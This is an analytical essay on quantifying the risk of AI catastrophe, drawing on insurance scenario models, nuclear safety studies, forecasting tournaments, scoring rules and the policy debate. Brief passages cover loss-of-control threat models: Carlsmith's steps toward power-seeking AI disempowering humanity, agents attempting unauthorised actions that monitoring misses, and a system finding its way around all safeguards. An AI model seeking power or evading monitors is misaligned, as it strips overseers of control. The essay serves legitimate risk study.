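The US terrorism insurance programme offers one way to estimate losses from attacks nobody has attempted. Its 2024 request to insurers described a car bomb with radioactive caesium at a particular corner in Atlanta, and specified the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the area affected. Insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical costs.

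*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this regularly for AI. One group would write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how often each might happen and how much it would cost. The organisation running the exercise would then update its overall estimate of the risk, publish the account and the estimates, and commission another account. Over time, analysts would become able to price events that nobody had previously imagined.

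In their basic model, catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, and each causes a random loss Z. If N events occur over t years:

total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

expected total loss = λ × t × average loss per event

A fuller version, called a Lévy process, adds a steady trend and small continuous fluctuations to these sudden losses. The sum of independent Lévy processes is also a Lévy process, so analysts can combine estimates for cyberattacks, biological weapons and other risks. Analysts can also calculate an exceedance probability, which is the chance of at least one loss above a given size within a given period. If catastrophes happen once in 50 years on average and a tenth of them exceed $100 billion, the chance of at least one that large within ten years is about 2%.

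Carpenter and colleagues use the model to calculate what an analyst loses by not speculating. If the analyst would have thought of a given scenario anyway with probability π, then on average:

underestimate of the annual loss = (1 − π) × λ × average loss per event

A $100 billion disaster that happens once in 1,000 years adds $100 million to the expected annual loss. If each analyst has a 20% chance of thinking of it, and those who do are right on average about how much it adds, analysts will underestimate the annual loss by an average of $80 million. But an analyst who thinks the disaster is five times as frequent as it really is will overestimate the loss by $400 million. Ignoring the disaster would be more accurate, since that estimate would be only $100 million too low.

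The main reason to keep the writers and underwriters separate is that a writer has to make a disaster convincing, and a vivid story can seem more probable than it is. Underwriters who had no part in writing the story can more easily give it a probability close to zero.

Details such as the location and wind speed make the loss easier to estimate, but the chance of a bomb at exactly that corner on that morning is negligible. So underwriters have to estimate the frequency of all similar attacks, and they could count the same risk more than once if several stories describe overlapping kinds of attack.

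The proposal is theoretical so far. The model assumes a constant rate of catastrophes, which is doubtful for AI, and a finite average loss, which would be hard to estimate if the tail is as heavy as those of wars or cyber losses. It also has no link to AI capability. SaferAI's method includes that link but omits unprecedented scenarios, so each approach could provide part of what the other lacks.

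### Loss of control without a baseline

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) intend SaferAI's method to cover loss of control as well, but they have tested it extensively only on cyberattacks. The method usually starts from how often a harm occurred without AI and adjusts that frequency upwards. Loss of control has no such baseline, because AI systems can't escape human control in a world without AI. The baseline is slightly easier to estimate for biological weapons, since the lack of attacks in recent years at least puts an upper limit on it.

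Other methods that Murray and colleagues review avoid precise frequencies. Chin describes the paths to loss of control and other catastrophes without putting a number on each step. Wisakanto and colleagues assign likelihoods to broad bands that span orders of magnitude. These bands suit the evidence better than precise percentages, but they can't show whether a change in capability has doubled the risk.

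The best-known numerical attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), in which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI that can plan and act strategically at a high level | 65% |
| Developers have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
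| Making it safe is much harder than making something unsafe but attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| This leads to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, but it is very sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Lowering every estimate by 10 percentage points gives 1.6%, and raising every estimate by 10 points (with the last capped at 100%) gives nearly 13%. Few people could defend choosing 40% over 50% for any of these steps. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

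All six numbers are personal judgements, and none is calculated from benchmark scores. A model for the coming year could use more data by starting from the number of hours that agents work with access to real systems, then estimating how often they attempt something unauthorised, how often monitoring misses the attempt, and how often the attempt causes severe harm. Tests and near misses offer some evidence about attempts and monitoring, but very little about how often attempts cause severe harm.

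The steps also probably share causes. An agent capable enough to do severe damage may be better at avoiding detection. Multiplying average rates would then underestimate the risk, as it did with the poorly defended targets.

### Nuclear power as a test

Nuclear engineers were among the first to use scenario models on this scale, and their predictions can now be compared with decades of reactor operation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, examined two American power stations. The analysts listed faults that could start an accident and traced what would happen if each safety system then worked or failed. They estimated the probabilities from data on pumps, valves and human error. Their best estimate was that a reactor core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years, with an upper bound of about once in 3,300.

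Nuclear power stations have since accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, so the best estimate implies about one core melt. Three major accidents have melted five cores: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. If accidents are independent and the best estimate is right, the chance of three or more is about 8%. Counting cores instead of accidents gives one melt per 4,000 reactor-years, which is close to the study's upper bound.

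The prediction did reasonably well for one made before any of these accidents, but the test isn't entirely fair in either direction. Chernobyl's Soviet design was very different from those in the study. In the United States, only one core has melted in nearly 5,000 reactor-years of commercial operation, and the best estimate gave a 22% chance of at least one over that period. American operators also made many safety changes after Three Mile Island, so the later record comes from reactors that differ from those the analysts studied.

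The study's account of how accidents happen was probably more valuable than its estimate of their overall probability. Designers had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the analysts found that small leaks, routine disturbances and operator mistakes contributed more to the risk. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, causing a small leak, and the operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling.

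Failures with a shared cause were a weakness of the method. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that burned through the cables of many safety systems. At Fukushima, one tsunami disabled the cooling of three reactors. A review led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, but the review supported wider use of the method. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

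If a scenario model for reactors could give a probability several times too low, a model for AI based on judgements about unfamiliar steps could easily be wrong by much more.

### When the model may be wrong

The chance of an error in the model matters most when the calculated probability is tiny. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg examine arguments that a particle collider could not destroy the Earth. Such an argument may give an extremely low probability of disaster, but that probability applies only if the argument is sound. The full calculation is:

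P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that the argument is". Suppose a safety analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is one in 10,000. The second half of the formula then contributes one in 10 million. The total is about 100 times the figure in the analysis, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

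The flaw could be in the underlying theory, in the way the model represents the world, or in the calculation. One of their examples is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The bomb's designers assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing to the explosion, but it contributed a great deal, and the bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted. Checking the designers' arithmetic more carefully wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

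The difficulty with the formula is estimating the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. This probability depends on what else we know about the danger, because a mistake in a safety argument doesn't by itself make a disaster likely. If we had good independent reasons to think a disaster was nearly impossible, a flaw in one argument would hardly matter. For a new kind of AI system, those reasons may be weak.

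Larger estimates are less sensitive to this problem. If a model gives 5%, and there is a 20% chance that it is wrong and the real figure is 2%, the combined estimate is 4.4%. The possibility of error therefore matters less for an estimate like Carlsmith's than for a claim that an AI system has a one in a trillion chance of causing a catastrophe.

A developer could calculate a very low risk of catastrophe by multiplying the failure rates of its safeguards. If six safeguards each fail independently once in 100 times, they all fail together once in a trillion times. But if there is a one in 1,000 chance that the AI system has found a way around all six, the risk is at least one in 1,000. Adding a seventh safeguard with the same weakness would make the calculated risk 100 times lower but barely change the actual risk.

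## How reliable are expert and forecaster estimates of AI catastrophe?

Scenario models rely on human judgement for steps that lack enough data. Some surveys instead ask people to estimate the probability of the whole catastrophe. These surveys usually compare the estimates of experts on AI, or on another relevant subject, with those of superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions, mostly up to two years ahead.

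### The 2026 survey

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), along with superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%.

Experts and superforecasters both gave such an event, if it ever happens, a 25% chance of happening by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these figures by the experts' probability that it ever happens gives roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They answered before the July attack on Hugging Face.

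For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the institute asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers:

| Catastrophe caused by AI by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
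|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The table shows how the panel itself linked average progress to the risk of rare catastrophes. The forecasters had to use judgment to fill in the last column because capability trends and the incident record can't supply it. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity.

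The answers are roughly consistent. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. Under slow progress, the median expert attributed about 30% of the total risk to AI. If AI contributes 2%, other causes contribute a little under 5%. The panel apparently expects the other dangers to be about equally likely in both scenarios, although medians from different questions don't combine exactly.

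### Why the ratio isn't a causal effect

The forecasters estimated how likely a catastrophe is in futures where progress turns out to be rapid. Those futures may differ from the slow ones in other ways, so the table doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2100 to a fifth.

Imagine that governments supervise AI loosely in half of all possible futures, with a 10% chance of catastrophe, and strictly in the other half, with a 1% chance. Progress is rapid in nine-tenths of the loose futures and one-tenth of the strict ones, but its speed has no effect on the risk. Then:

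chance of catastrophe given rapid progress = 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 1% = 9.1%

chance of catastrophe given slow progress = 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%

These figures are close to the panel's for 2100, but slowing progress in this example without changing the supervision would not prevent any catastrophes. The ratio could also understate the effect of speed. If an early disaster could slow AI down, the slow scenario includes some futures that are slow because a disaster happened.

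The forecasters' explanations describe a causal mechanism, the lack of time to adapt, so they probably see part of the fivefold difference as causal. The institute claims only that its scenarios partially identify the additional risk from rapid progress. The scenarios also specify progress only up to 2030, so the 2% estimate for 2100 has to include the possibility that a slow start could still lead to very capable AI by 2060.

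Turning the conditional forecasts into a single overall forecast would require a probability for each scenario. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that LEAP originally asked instead what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for what had happened. Someone who was certain that 30% of them would choose the slow scenario should answer 30%, but that isn't the same as giving the scenario a 30% chance of coming true.

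### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to Hadshar's summary, superforecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity at 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. AI experts put it at 0.35%, 5% and 12%, which is 35 times as high for 2030 and about 6 times as high for 2100.

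In a follow-up survey, superforecasters and experts estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, arrives by 2070. Under this condition, the median rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who responded, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. So both groups also expected more capable AI to multiply the risk several times, although the experts' initial median was about nine times the superforecasters'.

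Few participants changed their minds during months of discussion, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Part of the gap between experts and superforecasters may come from who took part, and a different set of experts might have given a different median. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quote the report's finding that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The comments also give dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

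By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows how much probability they gave to what happened on three benchmarks and in the International Mathematical Olympiad:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
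| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result in the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Another forecasting exercise, by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, gave similar results. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023 were in the far upper tail of what both AI experts and superforecasters had predicted. By the second year the AI experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

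Forecasters in the tournament overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about all technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and the experts' median was 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median didn't clearly beat the extended trend. This fits an earlier study described in *Long range subjective probability* (2016), in which political experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation on questions such as changes of leader, though they did better than random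 guessing.

Extrapolating past trends would usually have predicted typical AI progress at least as well as forecasters did. But catastrophes have no similar trend to extrapolate, and the tournament results are little help in choosing whose judgement to use instead. Accuracy on the short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with views on long-run risk, though with only 38 questions and little difference in accuracy between the groups, the tournament could easily have missed a modest relationship.

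The underestimates still matter for the risk forecasts. People who think faster progress is more dangerous should raise their risk estimates when progress is faster than they expected. That would bring the superforecasters of 2022 somewhat closer to the experts. How much closer depends on the link between progress and catastrophe, which none of the 38 answers tested.

### A capability that arrived early

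In the institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk, as of 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models acquired several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

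Most of the experts didn't expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030. Tests with the non-profit SecureBio indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

Taken literally, the experts' estimates imply that the risk might already have risen up to fivefold. But the experts had imagined this capability arriving in the 2030s, perhaps along with other changes that would make an attack easier. If a model passes the test years early, those changes may not have happened yet. The slow and rapid scenarios raise the same difficulty.

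A later experiment suggests that the test score was a poor measure of practical help. Active Site, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models helped novices with laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected about 27% of the novices with AI help to succeed, but only about 5% did. This time the superforecasters were more accurate than the biosecurity and virology experts.

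So forecasters expected AI to reach high test scores later than it did, but they were too quick to expect it to help beginners with laboratory work. These errors bias a risk estimate in opposite directions, so a forecaster who made both could still be nearly right by luck. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026.

Most participants slightly lowered their forecasts of an outbreak after seeing the trial's result, and their views converged to a much narrower range. They also predicted that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement from AI. Agreement is useful when it comes from shared evidence, but it doesn't establish that the agreed number is right. The same caution applies to *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which uses a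 scenario model to estimate that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%. Experts and superforecasters gave similar medians, but the model depends partly on expert judgement.

### Why "it will not happen" scores well

The no-change algorithm did well in the tournament partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Under almost any scoring method, predicting no change scores well until an unlikely event happens. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

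Suppose two forecasters answer 100 independent questions, each about an event with a true probability of 1%. The first always answers 0% and the second always answers 1%. For each event that doesn't happen, the first scores a perfect 0 and the second scores 0.0001. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the first forecaster wins. If exactly one happens, the second forecaster, who gave the correct probability, wins narrowly with an average score of 0.0099 against 0.0100.

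The logarithmic score is much harsher. It is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecaster who said 0% gets an infinite penalty if the event happens even once. Until then, though, this forecaster scores better than anyone who gave a higher probability. A good record from years without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that someone can judge the risk of one.

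Forecasters who give small but positive probabilities are harder still to tell apart. Suppose one says 1% and another says 0.1%, and nothing happens. The second forecaster gave this outcome a probability of 0.999 and the first gave it 0.99, so the evidence favours the second by a ratio of 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.009. With independent questions these ratios multiply. The number of uneventful questions needed to favour the second forecaster by 20 to 1 is:

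n = ln(20) / ln(0.999 / 0.99) = about 330

If each question covers one year, that takes 330 years. Asking hundreds of questions about different AI disasters in the same year wouldn't be enough, because the outcomes depend on the same models, companies and safeguards and so aren't independent. A single disaster would also favour the 1% forecaster by 10 to 1, cancelling out about 250 questions where nothing happened.

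The actual disagreement between the tournament's groups will be just as hard to settle. If no AI catastrophe happens by 2030, that will favour the superforecasters' 0.01% over the experts' 0.35% by 1.003 to 1. The less severe event in the 2026 survey offers a much better test. If it happens by 2050, that will favour the superforecasters' 70% over the public's 35% by 2 to 1, and if it doesn't, that will favour the public's estimate by slightly more.

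Forecasts for dates after 2030 could not be checked in time to reward accuracy, so the tournament used reciprocal scoring for them. Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest earned more. Participants with better scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts gave a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people.

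This may mean that the people who best understand others' reasoning have good reasons to be less worried. But superforecasters scored higher mainly by predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss their forecasts. Hadshar thinks there isn't enough evidence to show that reciprocal scores correlate with long-range accuracy.

### Scores that miss the tail

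The forecasts discussed so far are about whether an event happens. Forecasters can also give a probability distribution over possible outcomes, such as the size of losses from AI-enabled crime. These forecasts contain more information, but what they imply about extreme outcomes barely affects ordinary scores.

A standard score for distributions compares the forecast probability that the loss would exceed each threshold with the outcome, which is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. The score is the sum of the squared differences over all thresholds, so it is in dollars if the losses are.

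Suppose annual losses have a 0.1% chance of exceeding $1 billion, a 0.01% chance of exceeding $10 billion and so on, up to a maximum of $1 trillion. A forecaster gives the correct probabilities for losses up to $1 billion but says larger losses are impossible. This forecast leaves out about $6.9 million of expected annual loss. Under a scoring rule that squares errors in probability, a missed chance of one in 1,000 counts as only one in a million, so the forecast scores on average only about $1,000 a year worse than the true distribution. Random variation in the losses would hide a difference that small for an extremely long time.

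Choosing a different score doesn't remove the problem. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters do best on average by giving their honest probabilities. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) cite a proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that no such rule can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. Scores that give extra weight to extreme outcomes have the same limitation, and Allen and colleagues prove that using a set of scores doesn't remove it.

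They propose checking calibration in the tail directly. A forecaster is calibrated in the ordinary sense if, for example, events with a forecast probability of 10% happen 10% of the time. Tail calibration asks for the same agreement above a high threshold t, and it has two parts. One is how often outcomes pass the threshold:

occurrence ratio = share of outcomes above t / average forecast probability of exceeding t

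If a forecaster gives a 2% chance of a loss above $100 million on each of 1,000 occasions, about 20 such losses should occur. If 40 occur, the ratio of observed to expected events is 2, and the forecaster has underestimated how often these losses happen.

The other part is how large those outcomes are. Write F(y) for the forecast probability of an outcome no larger than y. For each outcome y above the threshold:

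position = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

A loss has a position of 0.9 if, under the forecast, 90% of the losses above the threshold should be smaller. If the forecast is right, the positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 4 of the 40 losses should lie above 0.9. If 12 do, the forecast tail is too light.

Both checks are necessary. A forecaster whose tail probabilities are all ten times too low fails the first check but can still pass the second by getting the relative sizes exactly right. Another might get the average frequency of large losses right but misjudge which occasions are dangerous. That forecaster passes the first check but fails the second, because the largest losses tend to occur when the forecaster expected small ones. Allen and colleagues also show that ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee tail calibration.

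They applied the method to European rainfall, where forecasts and outcomes are plentiful, but AI has no comparable record. In the 2026 survey, experts forecast the cybercrime losses that would be reported to the FBI in 2031. The median expert forecast $46 billion under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid case. These forecasts are valuable because people will be able to check them, but only against one annual total each.

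With no outcomes above the threshold, the occurrence ratio is zero and there are no positions to calculate. Forecasters could still use the method at lower thresholds, for example on insured losses above $10 million, if insurers published their forecasts and claims. Good results there would justify more trust in forecasts of losses that size, but not of losses 10,000 times larger.

### How the wording changes the number

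People's estimates of small probabilities also depend on the format they answer in. In a public survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Commenters on the institute's announcement debate what this means for the tournament, where participants answered in percentages.

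An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the participants, because most experts had already thought about the question and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that even a thousandfold effect would transform the results. The format may not be the only cause. Surveys often show examples of known probabilities to help people answer, and a list that includes the chance that a newborn becomes US president may draw people towards tiny numbers whether it uses odds or percentages. Testing both formats on experts and superforecasters, with the same examples, would separate these explanations.

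Experts are also subject to such effects. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some AI researchers for the year by which an event would have a given probability and others for the probability by a given year. Both versions should produce the same curve of probability over time, but the answers differed on every prediction question. The paper averaged the two versions, which is a reasonable compromise but doesn't show which was closer to the truth.

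*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a different format, which may have affected its results. In late 2025, 272 AI experts rated 24 kinds of risk over the next five years, in three rounds using the Delphi method. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democratic norms.

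The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carry on as they are. They rated AI systems with dangerous capabilities highest, at 21.5%. With practical safeguards in place, they still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

These figures are very high compared with the 2026 survey. Experts' answers in that survey implied roughly a 16% chance by 2031 of an event causing only 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability to a single category of catastrophe over a similar period. Part of the difference may come from the intangible harms, which the 2026 survey didn't count.

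The answer format is another likely reason. MIT FutureTech, the research group that displays the results, says that experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert with no idea what to answer might give each level 20 points, which is a 20% chance of catastrophe. The study averaged the answers, so if half the experts spread their points evenly and the other half gave catastrophe one point, the average would be 10.5%.

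Some experts clearly spread their points unevenly, because an even spread from everyone would give an average severity of 3 out of 5, and dangerous capabilities scored 3.49. But the format makes it easier to give 10 points than a tenth of a point. Saeri and colleagues describe the values as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and use 10% only as a reference level. The ranking of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages, because the format affects all 24 risks in a similar way.

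### Improving low-probability forecasts

Some of these problems have partial remedies. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends expressing probabilities below 1% as expected frequencies, keeping the same denominator throughout, and using more than one format where possible. In that form, the median expert's forecasts for 2030 are 8 in 10,000 under slow progress and 100 in 10,000 under rapid progress. The advice is about presenting numbers to readers, but a survey could also ask each question in two formats and have respondents reconcile their answers.

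Combining forecasts is harder for rare events than for common ones. People tend to overestimate small probabilities, and *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes one reason, the end-of-scale effect. Near zero, an estimate can err much further upwards than downwards. If the true probability is 0.1% and three forecasters say 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, their average is 0.37%, but their median is 0.1%. The median protects against a few high answers but not against an error that most forecasters share.

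Recalibration tries to correct shared errors by adjusting each forecast in light of past ones. A common formula is:

adjusted probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

When a is above 1, the formula moves forecasts away from 50%. With a = 2, a forecast of 10% becomes 1.2% and a forecast of 1% becomes 0.01%. The analyst has to estimate a from questions with known answers, and a small error in a can greatly change the forecast for a rare event. The adjustment can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. With a = 2, it would have lowered the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast of a gold-level result in the Mathematical Olympiad to 0.06%, even though the event was about to happen. In 2025, Allen and colleagues knew of no methods for recalibrating the tail of a distribution.

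The Forecasting Research Institute has been working on better methods for low-probability forecasts, a subject one of its employees called very little studied. For now, it is more practical to test forecasts of the steps towards a catastrophe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. LEAP already collects some forecasts of this kind, including ones for METR's time horizon, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

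Those forecasts will show within a few years who predicts capability well. Forecasts of practical effects, such as the laboratory trial's results or annual cybercrime losses, also test whether people understand what a capability does outside a benchmark.

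## Should decisions rest on probabilities of AI catastrophe?

Governments have to decide what to do about AI long before anyone can check the forecasts of catastrophe. Some researchers want officials to use the forecasts anyway, because every decision depends on some assumption about the risk. Others think forecasts this weak mislead more than they help.

### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a government can't legitimately restrict people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, without justifying it to them, and that an unsupported probability isn't a justification. A forecaster could support a probability by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by a record of good judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue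 that none of these works for human extinction caused by AI. They don't object to forecasting extinction as research, or to companies using the forecasts privately.

Induction needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to learn from. Car insurers can use past drivers, and choosing a different set of them might change a risk estimate by 20%. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

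Historical catastrophes provide a partial answer. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt counted 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which is a rate of about 2% a year. Events ten times as deadly were about a tenth as common, which gives a 0.2% yearly chance of losing a tenth of humanity, or 5% over 25 years.

A rate of 0.2% a year means only about one event since 1500, so the record can barely confirm it. Extending the same rule to the death of everyone would give one extinction every 5,000 years, which is hard to reconcile with our species having survived for roughly 300,000. The record also contains only wars, famines and epidemics. Steinhardt argues that AI shares some of their dangerous properties, such as the ability to copy itself, and expects it to add another 10 percentage points over the 25 years. That addition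 is twice the base rate and comes from personal judgement. We can use the historical record to notice when an estimate is out of proportion, but not to work out how much of the risk comes from AI.

Researchers can deduce the risk of an asteroid catastrophe. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physicists can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. AI has no comparable theory, so although Carlsmith's six-step estimate is deductive in form, every input is a judgement.

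That leaves the forecasters' own judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, an AI expert at the 75th percentile gave a probability of extinction at least 100 times that of a superforecaster at the 25th. Narayanan and Kapoor add that success on ordinary questions isn't evidence of skill with tiny probabilities. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to work on it. They set aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, arguing that people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof.

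That is a defensible rule about who has to justify a law, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A commenter on the essay objects that if the risk is too uncertain to estimate, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

### What explicit numbers are good for

When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist about technology because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence that people interpret the same number very differently. It is also a good reason to ask for numbers, since without the 15% listeners would have heard only that she was an optimist.

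*False Dichotomy Alert*, by the psychologists Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, argues that people who call one danger compelling and dismiss another are already judging probabilities, and that demagogues can more easily dominate the debate if those judgements stay hidden. Stating probabilities as numbers shows that people disagree, but not who is right. The numbers are most useful when people also give their reasons, since two people who both say 5% may disagree about every step behind that estimate.

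Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies only weakly to smaller, more frequent harms. Fraud and cyberattacks have reference classes, even if AI is changing them, and forecasters can learn from their mistakes within a year or two. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects.

Their argument about track records also weakens. They calculate that under the logarithmic score, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show that a perfect forecaster beats one who never goes below 1%. If the second forecaster never went below 10%, their formula would give about 10,000 forecasts. The calculation also assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If both answered the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1%, roughly 1,000 forecasts would be enough. Although insurers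 could collect that many forecasts of claims, nobody could collect that many independent forecasts of AI catastrophes.

Another comment under the essay points out that a policymaker needs to know how much a measure would change the risk, which an overall probability doesn't show. This problem applies to harms of every size. We can calculate the risk from asteroids if nobody does anything, but there is no such baseline for AI because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful.

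### Equal probabilities, unequal losses

Even a reliable probability may not be enough for a decision if losses are heavy-tailed. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) called it a "masquerade" to assess such risks with forecasting tournaments, where participants mostly predict whether an event will happen rather than how large the loss will be.

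Suppose two risks each have a 1% chance per year of causing a loss above $1 billion. With the first, such losses exceed $1 billion by only $100 million on average. The second follows a power law with a tail exponent of 1.1. For exponents above 1, Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, gives the average size of the losses that pass a high threshold:

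average loss above the threshold = threshold × exponent / (exponent − 1)

With an exponent of 1.1, the average is 11 times the threshold:

| | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion | 1% | 1% |
| Average size of such a loss | $1.1 billion | $11 billion |
| Expected annual cost of such losses | $11 million | $110 million |
| Yearly chance of a loss above $100 billion | practically zero | 1 in 16,000 |

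A forecaster who gave a 1% chance of a loss above $1 billion would be exactly right in both cases, without knowing that one risk costs ten times as much as the other. If large losses became half as common but three times as large, the forecast probability would fall even though the expected cost had risen by half.

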